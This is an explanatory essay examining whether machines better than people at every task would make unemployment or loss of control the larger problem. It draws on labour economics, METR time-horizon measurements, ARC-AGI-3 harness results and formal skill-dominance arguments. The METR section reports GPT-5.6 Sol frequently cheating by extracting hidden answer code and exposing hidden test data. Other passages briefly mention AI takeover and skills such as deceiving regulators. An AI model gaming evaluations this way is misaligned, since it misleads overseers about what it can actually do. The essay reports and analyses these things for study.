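# Machines Better Than People at Every Task, and What That Would Mean for Work and Power

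## The argument and the terms it uses

Technological unemployment is the loss of jobs to machines. People have feared it at least since machines entered the weaving trade, and economists have mostly answered that displaced workers find something else to do. Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the question. Earlier software followed steps that a programmer had written out, but current AI systems learn from examples and can learn tasks that nobody knows how to reduce to rules. In *What will remain for people to do*, the economist Susskind reports that the heads of the largest AI companies say that within about a decade they will build systems that outperform people at almost every mental task. He sees good reasons to discount such claims.

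One response to this prospect, the either-or argument, holds that lasting mass unemployment is the wrong thing to fear. Either people stay better than machines at something and keep paid work there, or machines become better at everything and unemployment is no longer people's largest problem. The argument appeals largely because it seems to cover every case in one sentence, but it depends heavily on words like "better" and "everything" that are less clear than they look.

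### Tasks, jobs and skills

A task is a piece of work defined by the result it must produce, such as a repaired pipe. A job is the collection of tasks that an employer or a customer pays one person to do. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the economists Autor and Thompson (2026) use a plumber to show the difference. She fixes pipes, but she also diagnoses faults, estimates costs, orders supplies, schedules appointments and explains problems to customers. If a machine takes over the cost estimates, she still has her job, with one fewer task.

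When a machine takes over one of a worker's tasks, the effect on her job depends on which task it was. Forty years ago, computers seemed likely to displace both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic and left them the difficult reconciliations. Their employment fell by 32% while their wages rose by 39%. Inventory clerks lost the tracking and pricing calculations that had once required training, and were left mostly with counting and stocking. Their wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%. Autor and Thompson explain the difference by how many people qualify for the remaining work, which is few when it is harder and many when it is easier. So the number of automated tasks is not enough to predict how many jobs will be lost or what the remaining ones will pay.

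While tasks describe the work, a skill bundle is the whole set of skills that a person or a system has, each at its own level. A restaurant cook might be fast with a knife, have a good palate and be bad at bookkeeping. An AI system also has a skill bundle, but its strengths and weaknesses may differ from a person's.

A producer has an absolute advantage when it makes more of something than another producer can from the same amount of input. In Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage*, a master weaver sets up the loom faster than the apprentice, spots faults sooner and weaves twice as many yards a day, so the master has an absolute advantage in every task in the workshop. To decide who should do which task, economists instead use comparative advantage, which depends on what each worker gives up by doing the task.

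Compute is the computing power that an AI system uses. When someone asks a chatbot to draft a letter, the request uses processors in a data centre for a few seconds, as well as electricity, and somebody pays for both. Compute is therefore an input to production, like flour in a bakery. The lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) include it alongside human labour in the equation for total output. In the model, compute grows exponentially, but the supply at any given moment is limited.

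An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting through tools, with little human direction. If a traveller asks for a cheap weekend in Lisbon, an ordinary chatbot suggests hotels, while an agent compares fares, checks the traveller's calendar, books and pays, and finds another flight if the airline cancels. The distinction matters for the second half of the either-or argument because a system that acts on its own can compete with people for more than wages.

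### The ordinary reply to fears of automation

Economists have a standard answer to the worry that machines destroy work. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates it in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013) with an economy that has 30 units of labour and makes only hot dogs and buns. A hot dog takes 2 units of labour to make and a bun takes 1. People eat them together, so the economy makes 10 of each, using 20 units on hot dogs and 10 on buns. Then a machine reduces the labour needed to make a hot dog to 1 unit.

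Ten hot dogs now need only 10 units of labour, which frees another 10 to make things that people want. Half of the freed labour goes to buns and half to more hot dogs, so the economy ends up with 15 of each. Someone who looks only at the hot dog trade misses this and sees half its workforce out of a job.

| | Labour on hot dogs | Labour on buns | Idle labour | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 of each |
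| After it, if freed workers stay idle | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 of each |
| After it, once they have moved | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 of each |

Everyone works in the last row, as in the first, and there is 50% more food. Yudkowsky claims that real economies have behaved this way for about four centuries. In developed countries that grow their own food, farmers fell from 95% of the population to 2%, and the other 93% did not end up unemployed. Economists use the term "lump of labour fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that an economy has a fixed amount of work, which machines use up.

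Autor and Thompson estimate that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in specialities that nobody had yet invented in 1940. They note that the statistical agencies did not recognise "web designer" as a job before 1990 or "data scientist" before 2018. Byrnes, in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, applies the same principle to a growing population. He argues that extra workers may push wages down for a while, but in the longer run people find new productive things to do and labour keeps its value.

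The longer run can last decades. In a reply to Yudkowsky, the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that the machines of the industrial revolution came into use in the 1770s or 1780s, but British workers saw large wage gains only in the 1840s. The gains also may not reach the people who took the losses. Autor and Thompson remark that factory workers displaced by machines rarely became computer programmers. The ordinary reply is compatible with all of this, since it denies only that automation permanently leaves large numbers of people without work.

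However, it works only if the workers have somewhere to go. In the example, they can go to the bun trade, which the machine has not touched, or to the part of hot dog making that still takes human labour. If the next machines could make both hot dogs and buns for less than it costs to keep a worker alive, no other task in this small economy would support the 30 units of labour, and the step from the second row of the table to the third would no longer be possible.

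Yudkowsky observes that the car left horses with no work that machines could not do better, and that the value of a horse's labour fell below the cost of its keep. He writes that the same would happen to people only if there were no job anywhere that they could do instead of nothing, because some program or robot did every task more cheaply. In 2013 he thought this was not happening, and he blamed unemployment at the time on weak spending, regulation and other changes since the 1950s.

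Whether the past is a guide here depends partly on what one thinks earlier machines replaced. A commenter on Yudkowsky's piece argued that they replaced brute force, and that machines are now taking over intelligence, which seems to be the last advantage people have. Autor and Thompson disagree, saying that machines replaced skilled human work from the start and that factories wiped out the handloom weavers' trade within decades. In their view, AI is new because it can acquire tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. Many tasks require such knowledge, and this long kept them out of computers' reach.

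### The either-or argument in steps

In the either-or argument, the ordinary reply holds as long as there are other tasks for people to move to. The argument is about what else would be true if there were none.

1. Either people remain the more capable party at something, or machines become the more capable party at everything.
2. In the first case, people keep paid work.
3. In the second case, the same superiority extends to strategy, persuasion and politics, so control and power matter more than jobs.
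4. So lasting mass unemployment is never the main problem.

The first three lines are the premises and the fourth is the conclusion. Premise 2 states the assumption behind the hot dog example, that people are still better than machines at some tasks and move into that work. Premise 3 takes "everything" literally, so a machine must beat people at negotiation as well as at accountancy, nursing and plumbing. Such a machine can also use its negotiating skill outside the labour market.

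The conclusion is also limited to lasting unemployment, so it allows for painful transitions. It isn't reassuring either, because it ranks unemployment below some other problem, and in the second case that problem could be very bad.

Yudkowsky reached nearly the same conclusion in 2013, but his argument depends on speed. He expected that an AI past some threshold of ability would improve itself far beyond the human level before moderately capable systems had time to crowd people out of the economy, because businesses take years to adopt a technology and a program rewriting its own code does not have to wait for them. After that, everything would depend on how its builders had designed it. People would live well if the builders had made it care about them, and otherwise it would use their atoms for something else. He does not expect either outcome to leave a population of poor and jobless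 humans looking for janitorial work. He compares asking what such a system would do to the labour market to asking how the Moon's crashing into the Earth would affect trade between the United States and China.

People do confuse job loss with threats to human survival. *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* recalls a 2023 Senate hearing at which Senator Blumenthal quoted to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Altman's own statement that superhuman intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. People on Twitter mocked the exchange, and the joke works only for someone who thinks jobs and survival are separate questions, as the either-or argument assumes.

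### Who disputes which premise

Economists tend to dispute the link premise 2 draws between being better at something and having paid work, and they dispute it in both directions.

Some say that people could still have work without being better than machines at anything. Susskind supposes that machines perform every economically useful task more productively than people, and gives three reasons why some tasks might still remain for human workers. The first is comparative advantage. The second is that customers sometimes want a person to do the task. Chess audiences evidently do, since human chess is as popular as it has been in decades even though computers have long beaten the best players. The third is that many people believe some decisions morally ought to rest with a human being. He adds that none of these reasons guarantees a wage anyone could live on. Noah Smith is more hopeful about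 wages. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he argues that well-paid work could remain plentiful however good AI becomes, provided that something limits the quantity of AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of compute or restrictions on the land and energy that data centres may use.

The opposite complaint is that people may be in trouble even if they remain better than machines at something. Autor and Thompson describe two futures much like the two cases of premise 1, one in which people find new kinds of expert work and one in which human labour loses all its scarcity value. They think serious trouble could come before the second. Labour receives about 60% of the value added in industrialised economies, and they write that if that share dropped steeply within a decade or two, democratic politics could founder "even while human work remains." *Why I'm Worried About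 Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that many existing office jobs survive because of personal connections and organisational friction, rather than because people are really better at them, and that the friction may wear away.

It is also unclear which people premise 2 refers to. Yudkowsky cites an analysis by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines at first make workers more productive and raise their wages, and later replace them and drive wages down. If machines gradually overtook the least skilled workers and then the next group, some people could still be better than machines at something while a growing share of people were better at nothing.

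Writers on catastrophic AI risk direct most of their objections at premise 3. They usually accept that the superiority would spread to strategy and politics, but many reject ranking the loss of jobs against the loss of control. Grace (2026), for example, argues in *AI unemployment and AI extinction* that losing wages and losing influence are largely the same process. One commenter under *In defense of technological unemployment as the main AI concern* disagrees, replying that the danger lies in a conflict over resources that both sides want, and that if this counts as unemployment, so do wars and violent revolutions. Another objection, from Karnofsky in *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, is that the gravest dangers could arrive while people are still employable, a case that the argument treats as safe.

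AI-risk writers also distrust the models behind the economists' objections. According to *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, those models usually assume that the state will keep enforcing property rights and that people's preferences are their own and fairly stable. The essay compares people among far more capable machines to a five-year-old among adults. The child has wishes, but her parents can usually change them, often just by pointing out consequences she had not thought of. The law protects her because she cannot protect herself.

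## What it means to be better at one task

The first premise of the either-or argument depends on whether people remain better than machines at something. That can be hard to settle even for a single task, because "better at this task" is incomplete until someone decides which people to compare the machine with, what to measure, how reliably the work must succeed, what conditions each will work under, and which tools each may use.

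In an invented case, an AI system translates a commercial lease from Polish into English with fewer mistakes than the median bilingual office worker. It does worse than a translator who has specialised in property law for twenty years, because she knows which Polish terms have no English equivalent and explains them in a note. The gap is wider when a lawyer checks her draft.

These verdicts concern only quality. The system finishes in two minutes and costs less than a dollar, while the specialist needs two days and charges several hundred. A tenant who only wants a rough idea of the lease before viewing the building should use the machine.

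Suppose a newer system beats the specialist's translation in 95 leases out of 100. In the other five it makes a serious error, such as dropping the "not" from a clause on who pays for repairs. She makes an error that serious once in 200 leases. The system does better on a typical lease, but it makes serious errors ten times as often. A landlord with millions at stake would probably still hire her.

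Engineers might then bring the system's error rate below the specialist's on leases that arrive as clean, typed files. But real leases come with handwritten amendments and references to side letters that nobody attached. The specialist phones the client and asks for the missing letter, while the system translates what it has, so she again does the better job. If the client gives the system an email account and access to the company's archive, it can find the letter or ask for it, and it outperforms her again. She could also correct the system's draft, but the better performer would then be a team of a person and a machine.

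These verdicts don't contradict each other, because each applies to one setting of the five conditions. A claim that machines have overtaken people at translation is too vague to check unless it specifies those conditions. Two measurements from 2026 show how much the conditions can matter.

### How long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete

The nonprofit METR tests AI systems, and its best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR has a set of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and records how long the successful attempts take. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t. In its simplest form the curve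 is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(b ln t − a))

where a and b are numbers that METR estimates from the agent's results. The chance falls as tasks get longer, and it reaches one half where ln t = a/b. That value of t is the 50% time horizon. An 80% chance of success requires a task that is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b). If b were 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of one hour.

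The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent spends on them. When the agent succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person. The horizon also doesn't imply even odds on every task of that length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew in advance which tasks GPT-5 always completed could rely on it completely for those.

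In June 2026, METR (2026) applied the method to a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and got three very different estimates, depending on how it treated the model's frequent cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On another, its intermediate submissions contained code that exposed information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

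| How METR scores the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | far outside the range METR trusts |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the highest figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The lowest puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The middle row has such a wide interval because excluding the cheating attempts leaves METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI supplied those scores and reviewed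 the post before publication, though METR says it did not change any conclusions because of the review.

The rows differ largely because they define the task differently. If the task is to produce a program that passes the hidden tests, a system that reads the tests and writes code to satisfy them has succeeded. An employer normally wants a program that also works in the cases the tests leave out, so METR's usual rule suits an employer better. However, when a model cheats, METR cannot tell whether it could have done the work honestly, so the rule mixes ability with conduct. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

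The professionals METR uses for comparison have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task with little or no background, like a new hire or a freelancer. METR expects someone who already knew the project to be faster. METR also bases a task's length only on successful human attempts, so the horizon doesn't reflect how often people fail. We therefore can't infer from an 11-hour horizon whether the system or a person would be more reliable on an 11-hour task.

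Most criticism of the measure concerns the test conditions. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin draws on METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work. According to that list, the tasks also involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and they rarely set tight limits on resources. Witkin concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

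Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam finds that the systems handle much shorter tasks in this data than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. The benchmark figures could still be right, because a system may handle long tasks when they are tidy but only much shorter ones when they are untidy. Performance on untidy tasks is the better guide to what AI means for jobs.

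Later work has made it harder to read a simple trend from this measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming, as the formula above does, that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

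*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is a second-hand account of a few tasks, but it fits the earlier finding that agents do worse when their work can't be scored automatically.

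### The software around GPT-6 Astra

In the second case, the score depends on the model's tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on which levels the player completes and how many actions it needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026, depending on the software it played through.

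Such software, called a harness, shows the game to the model, passes its moves back and determines what the model can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so the model can keep using them.

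ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with reasoning effort set to "none", the adapter run beat the best Standard run by 34 points. TNW also admits that it, like many others, had wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness.

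OpenAI had already shown how large the effect could be with the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company let the model retain its reasoning and compress its history in July. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but the same GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with OpenAI's harness.

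ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing one company's model with another's, and believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to manage under those conditions. For comparing models with people, there is a good case for using the score achieved with the adapter, because human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago and don't have to rely on notes. A customer who wanted games solved would also use whichever harness worked best. But a score achieved with the adapter should be credited to the model and its software together.

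ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. Astra built maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize warns against comparing these results directly with those of its human players, because the players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

Those players were about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it, which again excludes those who failed. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In a statement in OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark." This is parity with a typical successful player, and a practised player might do much better.

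The result also changes if the measure is cost. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay for roughly 1,470 human attempts without bonuses. Unless the test set contains more games than that, people were cheaper. ARC Prize also calculates the cost of the electricity that would power a human brain, which is less than a tenth of a cent per game. People are far cheaper by that measure, but no employer could hire them at that price.

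ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and most human work has neither.

### Tasks that depend on who performs them

For some tasks, part of what people want is that a particular person, or at least some person, does them. This isn't true of translating a lease, which reads the same whoever translated it. But a friend or a chatbot can only draft an apology, which counts only if the person who did the wrong offers it and means it. Marathon spectators who learned that the winner was a robot would feel that they had not seen the race they came for, which was one between people.

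A rough test of whether a task is defined by its result alone is whether the customer would still have what she wanted if she found out afterwards that a machine had done the work. If she wouldn't, who does the work is part of the task's definition.

In *Work makes a comeback*, Carne gives politics and professional sport as examples of work that machines will never take over. He argues that governing is at least as much about making choices as about carrying them out competently, and that a society whose members disagree needs some way to choose. This is a good reason to think that people will go on holding office, but a weaker reason to think that they will keep doing the work that surrounds it. A minister also forecasts, negotiates and writes speeches, and people could judge the results without knowing who produced them. A machine might do each of these tasks better while the minister stayed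 in office. The office itself is also less protected from machines than making an apology is, since legislators could change the law on who may hold office.

Carne also mentions radiologists, who still have plenty of work ten years after a famous claim that hospitals should stop training them. This example doesn't fit with the others, because a patient wants a correct reading of her scan and would presumably accept one from a machine that was reliably better. Radiologists may have kept their jobs because machines cannot yet do all of the work or because hospitals change slowly, and either could change.

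Chess is the most common example, and at first it seems to be a problem for the either-or argument. Engines outplay every human, yet professional players still have careers. No engine can be the human world champion, which might suggest that machines can never be better than people at every task.

But the example combines two tasks. One is finding the strongest move in a position, which engines do far better than people. A player preparing an opening consults an engine and has little reason to pay a grandmaster merely to calculate. The other is winning a contest that only people may enter. Chess careers therefore don't show that people produce any result better than machines do. They do support Susskind's point that people can have paid work without being better than machines at anything, although how much work a preference for human performers could sustain depends on what customers would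 pay for it.

The distinction matters for the either-or argument because its first premise would be useless if "every task" were taken completely literally. If being a human chess champion counted as a task, people would be better at something no matter what machines could do. The argument would then imply that a world was safe even if machines planned and persuaded better than everyone in it, and its third premise, about strategy and politics, would never apply.

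Some tasks remain hard to classify. A machine might be able to help a patient who wants to feel calmer. But if she wants another person to care about her, no machine can do that, and one that passed for human would only be deceiving her. Many patients probably want both and could not say how much they want each.

From here on, "every task" means every task whose result one can specify without saying who or what must produce it. A machine is better at such a task if it matches the best human specialists and teams in quality, speed and reliability, and beats them in at least one of these. Both work under the conditions of the actual job and with their usual tools, except that the people cannot use the AI systems they are competing against. Astra's score does not meet this demanding standard even for the ARC-AGI-3 games, because ARC Prize compared it with typical players. METR timed newcomers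 to each software project, so its horizons do not meet the standard for software either.

The definition of "better" does not include cost. A machine can be better at a task and still be too expensive to use, in which case a person may do the work instead.

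## Comparing whole bundles of skills

Most people would decline to say whether a good cook or a good accountant is more skilled overall. The either-or argument requires the same kind of judgment about people and machines, across all tasks at once, and some writers think no such judgment makes sense.

### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (April 2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He rejects the idea that intelligence is like loudness, with small animals at the low end, geniuses much higher and machines soon above everyone. He says there is no scientific evidence for ranking animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where several thousand acorns are, which is far beyond any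 person, though it is much less capable in other ways.

Kelly also predicts that AI systems will exceed people in many dimensions, but that no single system will be better than people at everything they do. His reason is an engineers' rule that nobody can optimise every dimension of a design at once. A Swiss army knife, for example, does many jobs but none of them very well. He points out that machines as a class can beat a person's physical achievements, but after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at all of them.

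The prediction that nobody will build a machine better than people at everything is inconsistent with the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because describing such a machine gives the phrase a meaning. The trade-off argument also supports the prediction less than it seems to. If skills trade off against each other, a general-purpose machine will lose to specialised machines. But human minds involve trade-offs too, so the machine could still be better than people at every task, just as every blade on one Swiss army knife can be better than its counterpart on another.

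The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on a Princeton University blog. He was willing to suppose that intelligence has many dimensions. Playing centre field in baseball does too, since it takes running, throwing, telling balls from strikes, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Yet every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the position than Felten, because each of them beats him at every one of these skills, so the comparison doesn't depend on how much each skill matters. If machine intelligence stays multidimensional, Felten expects machines to overtake people gradually, one dimension at a time.

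A commenter on the post liked the analogy but found it incomplete. He said people know fairly well what skills centre field requires and can measure them, but he doubted that anyone understands intelligence as well. This is a fair objection to ranking intelligence, but a weaker one to the either-or argument, which compares performance at tasks. Employers and customers know what results they want even where psychologists disagree about what intelligence consists of. However, the list of tasks is enormous, and nobody has written it down.

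In *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) ridicule the step from "there are many measures" to "there is no comparison". The paper is dated 1 April 2017, a few weeks before Kelly's essay, so the kind of argument it mocks was already in circulation. It offers seven "proofs" that no machine can ever be larger than a human being. In one, they question what "human-level largeness" could mean, since it might refer to height, volume, weight, or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. There are infinitely many such measures, they argue, and people who worry about supersized machines never say which they have in mind. They conclude that any future machine will surely be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. In a footnote, they grant that lamp posts already appear to exceed human size "in narrow dimensions."

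Garfinkel and colleagues show that two things can sometimes be ranked even when they differ on many dimensions. A container ship is larger than a person because it is taller, longer, wider and heavier. A lamp post is taller than a person but narrower, so whether it is larger depends on the measure.

The joke also relies on agreement about what counts as size. A ship is less dense than a person, but nobody concludes that the person is larger in that respect. People agree much less about what counts as a skill. They could argue over whether tact is one skill or five, or whether remembering where acorns are buried belongs on the list at all. Measures of size also tend to rise together, since a thing that is much longer and wider than another usually weighs more too. We need statistics to find out whether mach
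es' skills also rise together, because an analogy with ships can't show that.

### Dominance and weighted scores

Suppose that people have agreed on a list of n skills and can say, for each one, which of two parties is better. Let a₁ to aₙ be the levels of party A and b₁ to bₙ the levels of party B. Then A dominates B if

aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every skill i, and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one skill i.

A major-league centre fielder dominates Felten in this sense. The definition doesn't add skills together, so it requires no exchange rate between running and throwing. It doesn't require units for them either, only a ranking from worse to better for each skill.

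Mathematicians call a relation like dominance a strict partial order. Nothing dominates itself, and two parties cannot dominate each other. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. The order is partial because some pairs have no ranking. The following scores out of ten are invented.

| Skill | Person | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Bookkeeping | 5 | 6 | 8 |
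| Negotiation | 8 | 3 | 4 |

The newer system dominates the older one. Neither the person nor the newer system ranks above the other, because the system is better at translation and bookkeeping and the person is better at negotiation. Better tests wouldn't produce a ranking, since the scores in the table are already exact.

Anyone who wants a ranking anyway can build an index by multiplying each score by a weight and adding up the results. The index ranks every pair of bundles except those that tie.

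| Weights for translation, bookkeeping and negotiation | Person | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 6.3 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 | 7.0 | 4.4 | 5.8 |

The newer system beats the person when all the skills have equal weights, but the person wins when negotiation has most of the weight. If translation and bookkeeping are kept at equal weights, the person moves ahead when negotiation's share of the total passes 3/7, or about 43%. The newer system beats the older one under any positive weights because it scores higher on every skill.

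Conversely, if one party comes out ahead under every possible set of positive weights, it must dominate the other. If it were behind on even one skill, putting nearly all the weight on that skill would reverse the result. People who disagree about weights are therefore certain to agree on which party is more capable only when one dominates the other. Anyone who calls one party more capable without showing dominance has chosen weights, perhaps without noticing.

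A weakness of dominance is that it becomes rarer as the list of skills gets longer. Adding a skill can end one party's dominance over another, but it can't create dominance when each party is already better at something. Splitting a skill into parts has the same effect, since a chef may be better than her apprentice at cooking but worse at omelettes. People who want to show that they still lead at something can usually do so by dividing tasks finely enough, so the claim means little unless they say how much of the world's work that lead covers.

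### Where the weights could come from

For a question about jobs, the natural way to weight skills is by their market prices. If customers pay three times as much for an hour of negotiation as for an hour of bookkeeping, negotiation gets three times the weight. The index then roughly tracks what each party could earn.

However, prices change, partly because of machines. Suppose translation, bookkeeping and negotiation start at the same price, so the newer system leads the person by 7.0 to 6.3. Firms then install thousands of copies of the system, translation and bookkeeping become plentiful, and their prices fall to a third of the price of negotiation. The weights are now 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the person leads by 7.0 to 5.8, although neither's skills have changed.

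Coey (2026) describes an extreme version, in which output is the smaller of two quantities, Y = min(A, B), and AI can supply A but not B. With 100 units of A and 10 units of B, output is 10. Another unit of A adds nothing, while another unit of B raises output to 11, so B gets all the weight and the people who supply it prosper.

A milder change may be happening in software. In his 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides the work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. Coding was perhaps a third of the work to begin with. Narayanan says that AI is shrinking that third and that the other two parts are, if anything, growing.

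These shifts favour people only while machines don't do the scarce work. If the newer system learned to negotiate at level 9, the price of negotiation would fall too, and no set of weights could put the person ahead. Prices also leave out skills that nobody buys openly, such as deceiving a regulator or planning a coup, which matter greatly to the argument's third premise, about strategy and politics. An index built from prices could therefore rank people above machines even if the machines had every skill they needed to take control.

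Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for weights that owe nothing to human demand. They measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game of chess, and they cap the total reward at 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

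where the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer program can describe. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each extra bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

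The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the evidence is the best one. Asked for the next number after 2, 4, 6 and 8, nearly everyone answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter count the preference for the simple pattern as part of intelligence, and their weights give higher scores to agents that have it.

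The index can rank two systems even when neither dominates the other. One of their examples compares Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well. Deep Blue is far better at chess but useless elsewhere, so neither dominates. The index ranks the basic program higher because it learns simple patterns in almost every environment, while chess is only one environment and has a small weight.

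This verdict is sensible, but the method has serious problems. No program can compute K exactly, so the score can only be approximated. K also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used for the descriptions. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for K itself. But the index uses K in an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits multiplies a weight by about a million. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) conclude that the measure is entirely subjective, even though Hutter is one of its two inventors. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments needing 100 bits or fewer to describe determine almost the whole score, although almost all environments need more. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, and running a hospital takes more than that to describe,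 so skill at it would hardly count.

Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates any other if the list contains every environment that a computer can describe. This is roughly because wherever two agents behave differently, some environment rewards what one does and gives the other nothing. On that list, even an agent that presses the same button forever is the best in some strange environment, and no machine could dominate people. Dominance is useful only on a shorter list, such as the tasks whose results somebody wants.

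### Three possible outcomes

Unless all scores are equal, comparing people and machines on such a list has three possible outcomes: people dominate, machines dominate, or the profile is mixed, with machines ahead on some skills and people on others. Felten thought the world had already been in the mixed state for years and might stay in it for quite a while.

People sometimes shorten the first premise of the either-or argument to "one side must be more capable". This is false if "more capable" means dominance, because neither side dominates when each is better at some tasks. If it means a higher score on a weighted index, the claim is true except when the scores tie, but only because choosing weights guarantees an answer. Someone who chooses different weights can get the opposite answer from the same facts.

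The full premise says that either people are better at some task or machines are better at every task. If tasks are compared one at a time and ties count for the machines, this is always true, because it covers all three outcomes: people lead on every task, machines lead on every task, or each leads on some. But it groups mixed outcomes with human dominance, even though in a mixed outcome people might lead on 900 tasks in a thousand or on only one.

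People might also lead on the wrong skills. Suppose machines are better at strategy, persuasion and research, and people are better only at judging perfume and a few hundred other crafts. According to the argument, people would then keep their work and need not worry about control, although machines would already have the skills that make control a worry. Or suppose people lead at strategy and politics and little else, and machines do nearly everything that most people now do for a living. Human control would then be fairly secure, but unless the few remaining tasks could employ almost everyone, mass unemployment might well be the largest problem, which the argument's conclusion rules out. So even if the first premise is beyond doubt, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the other premises, which have to specify which skills people keep.

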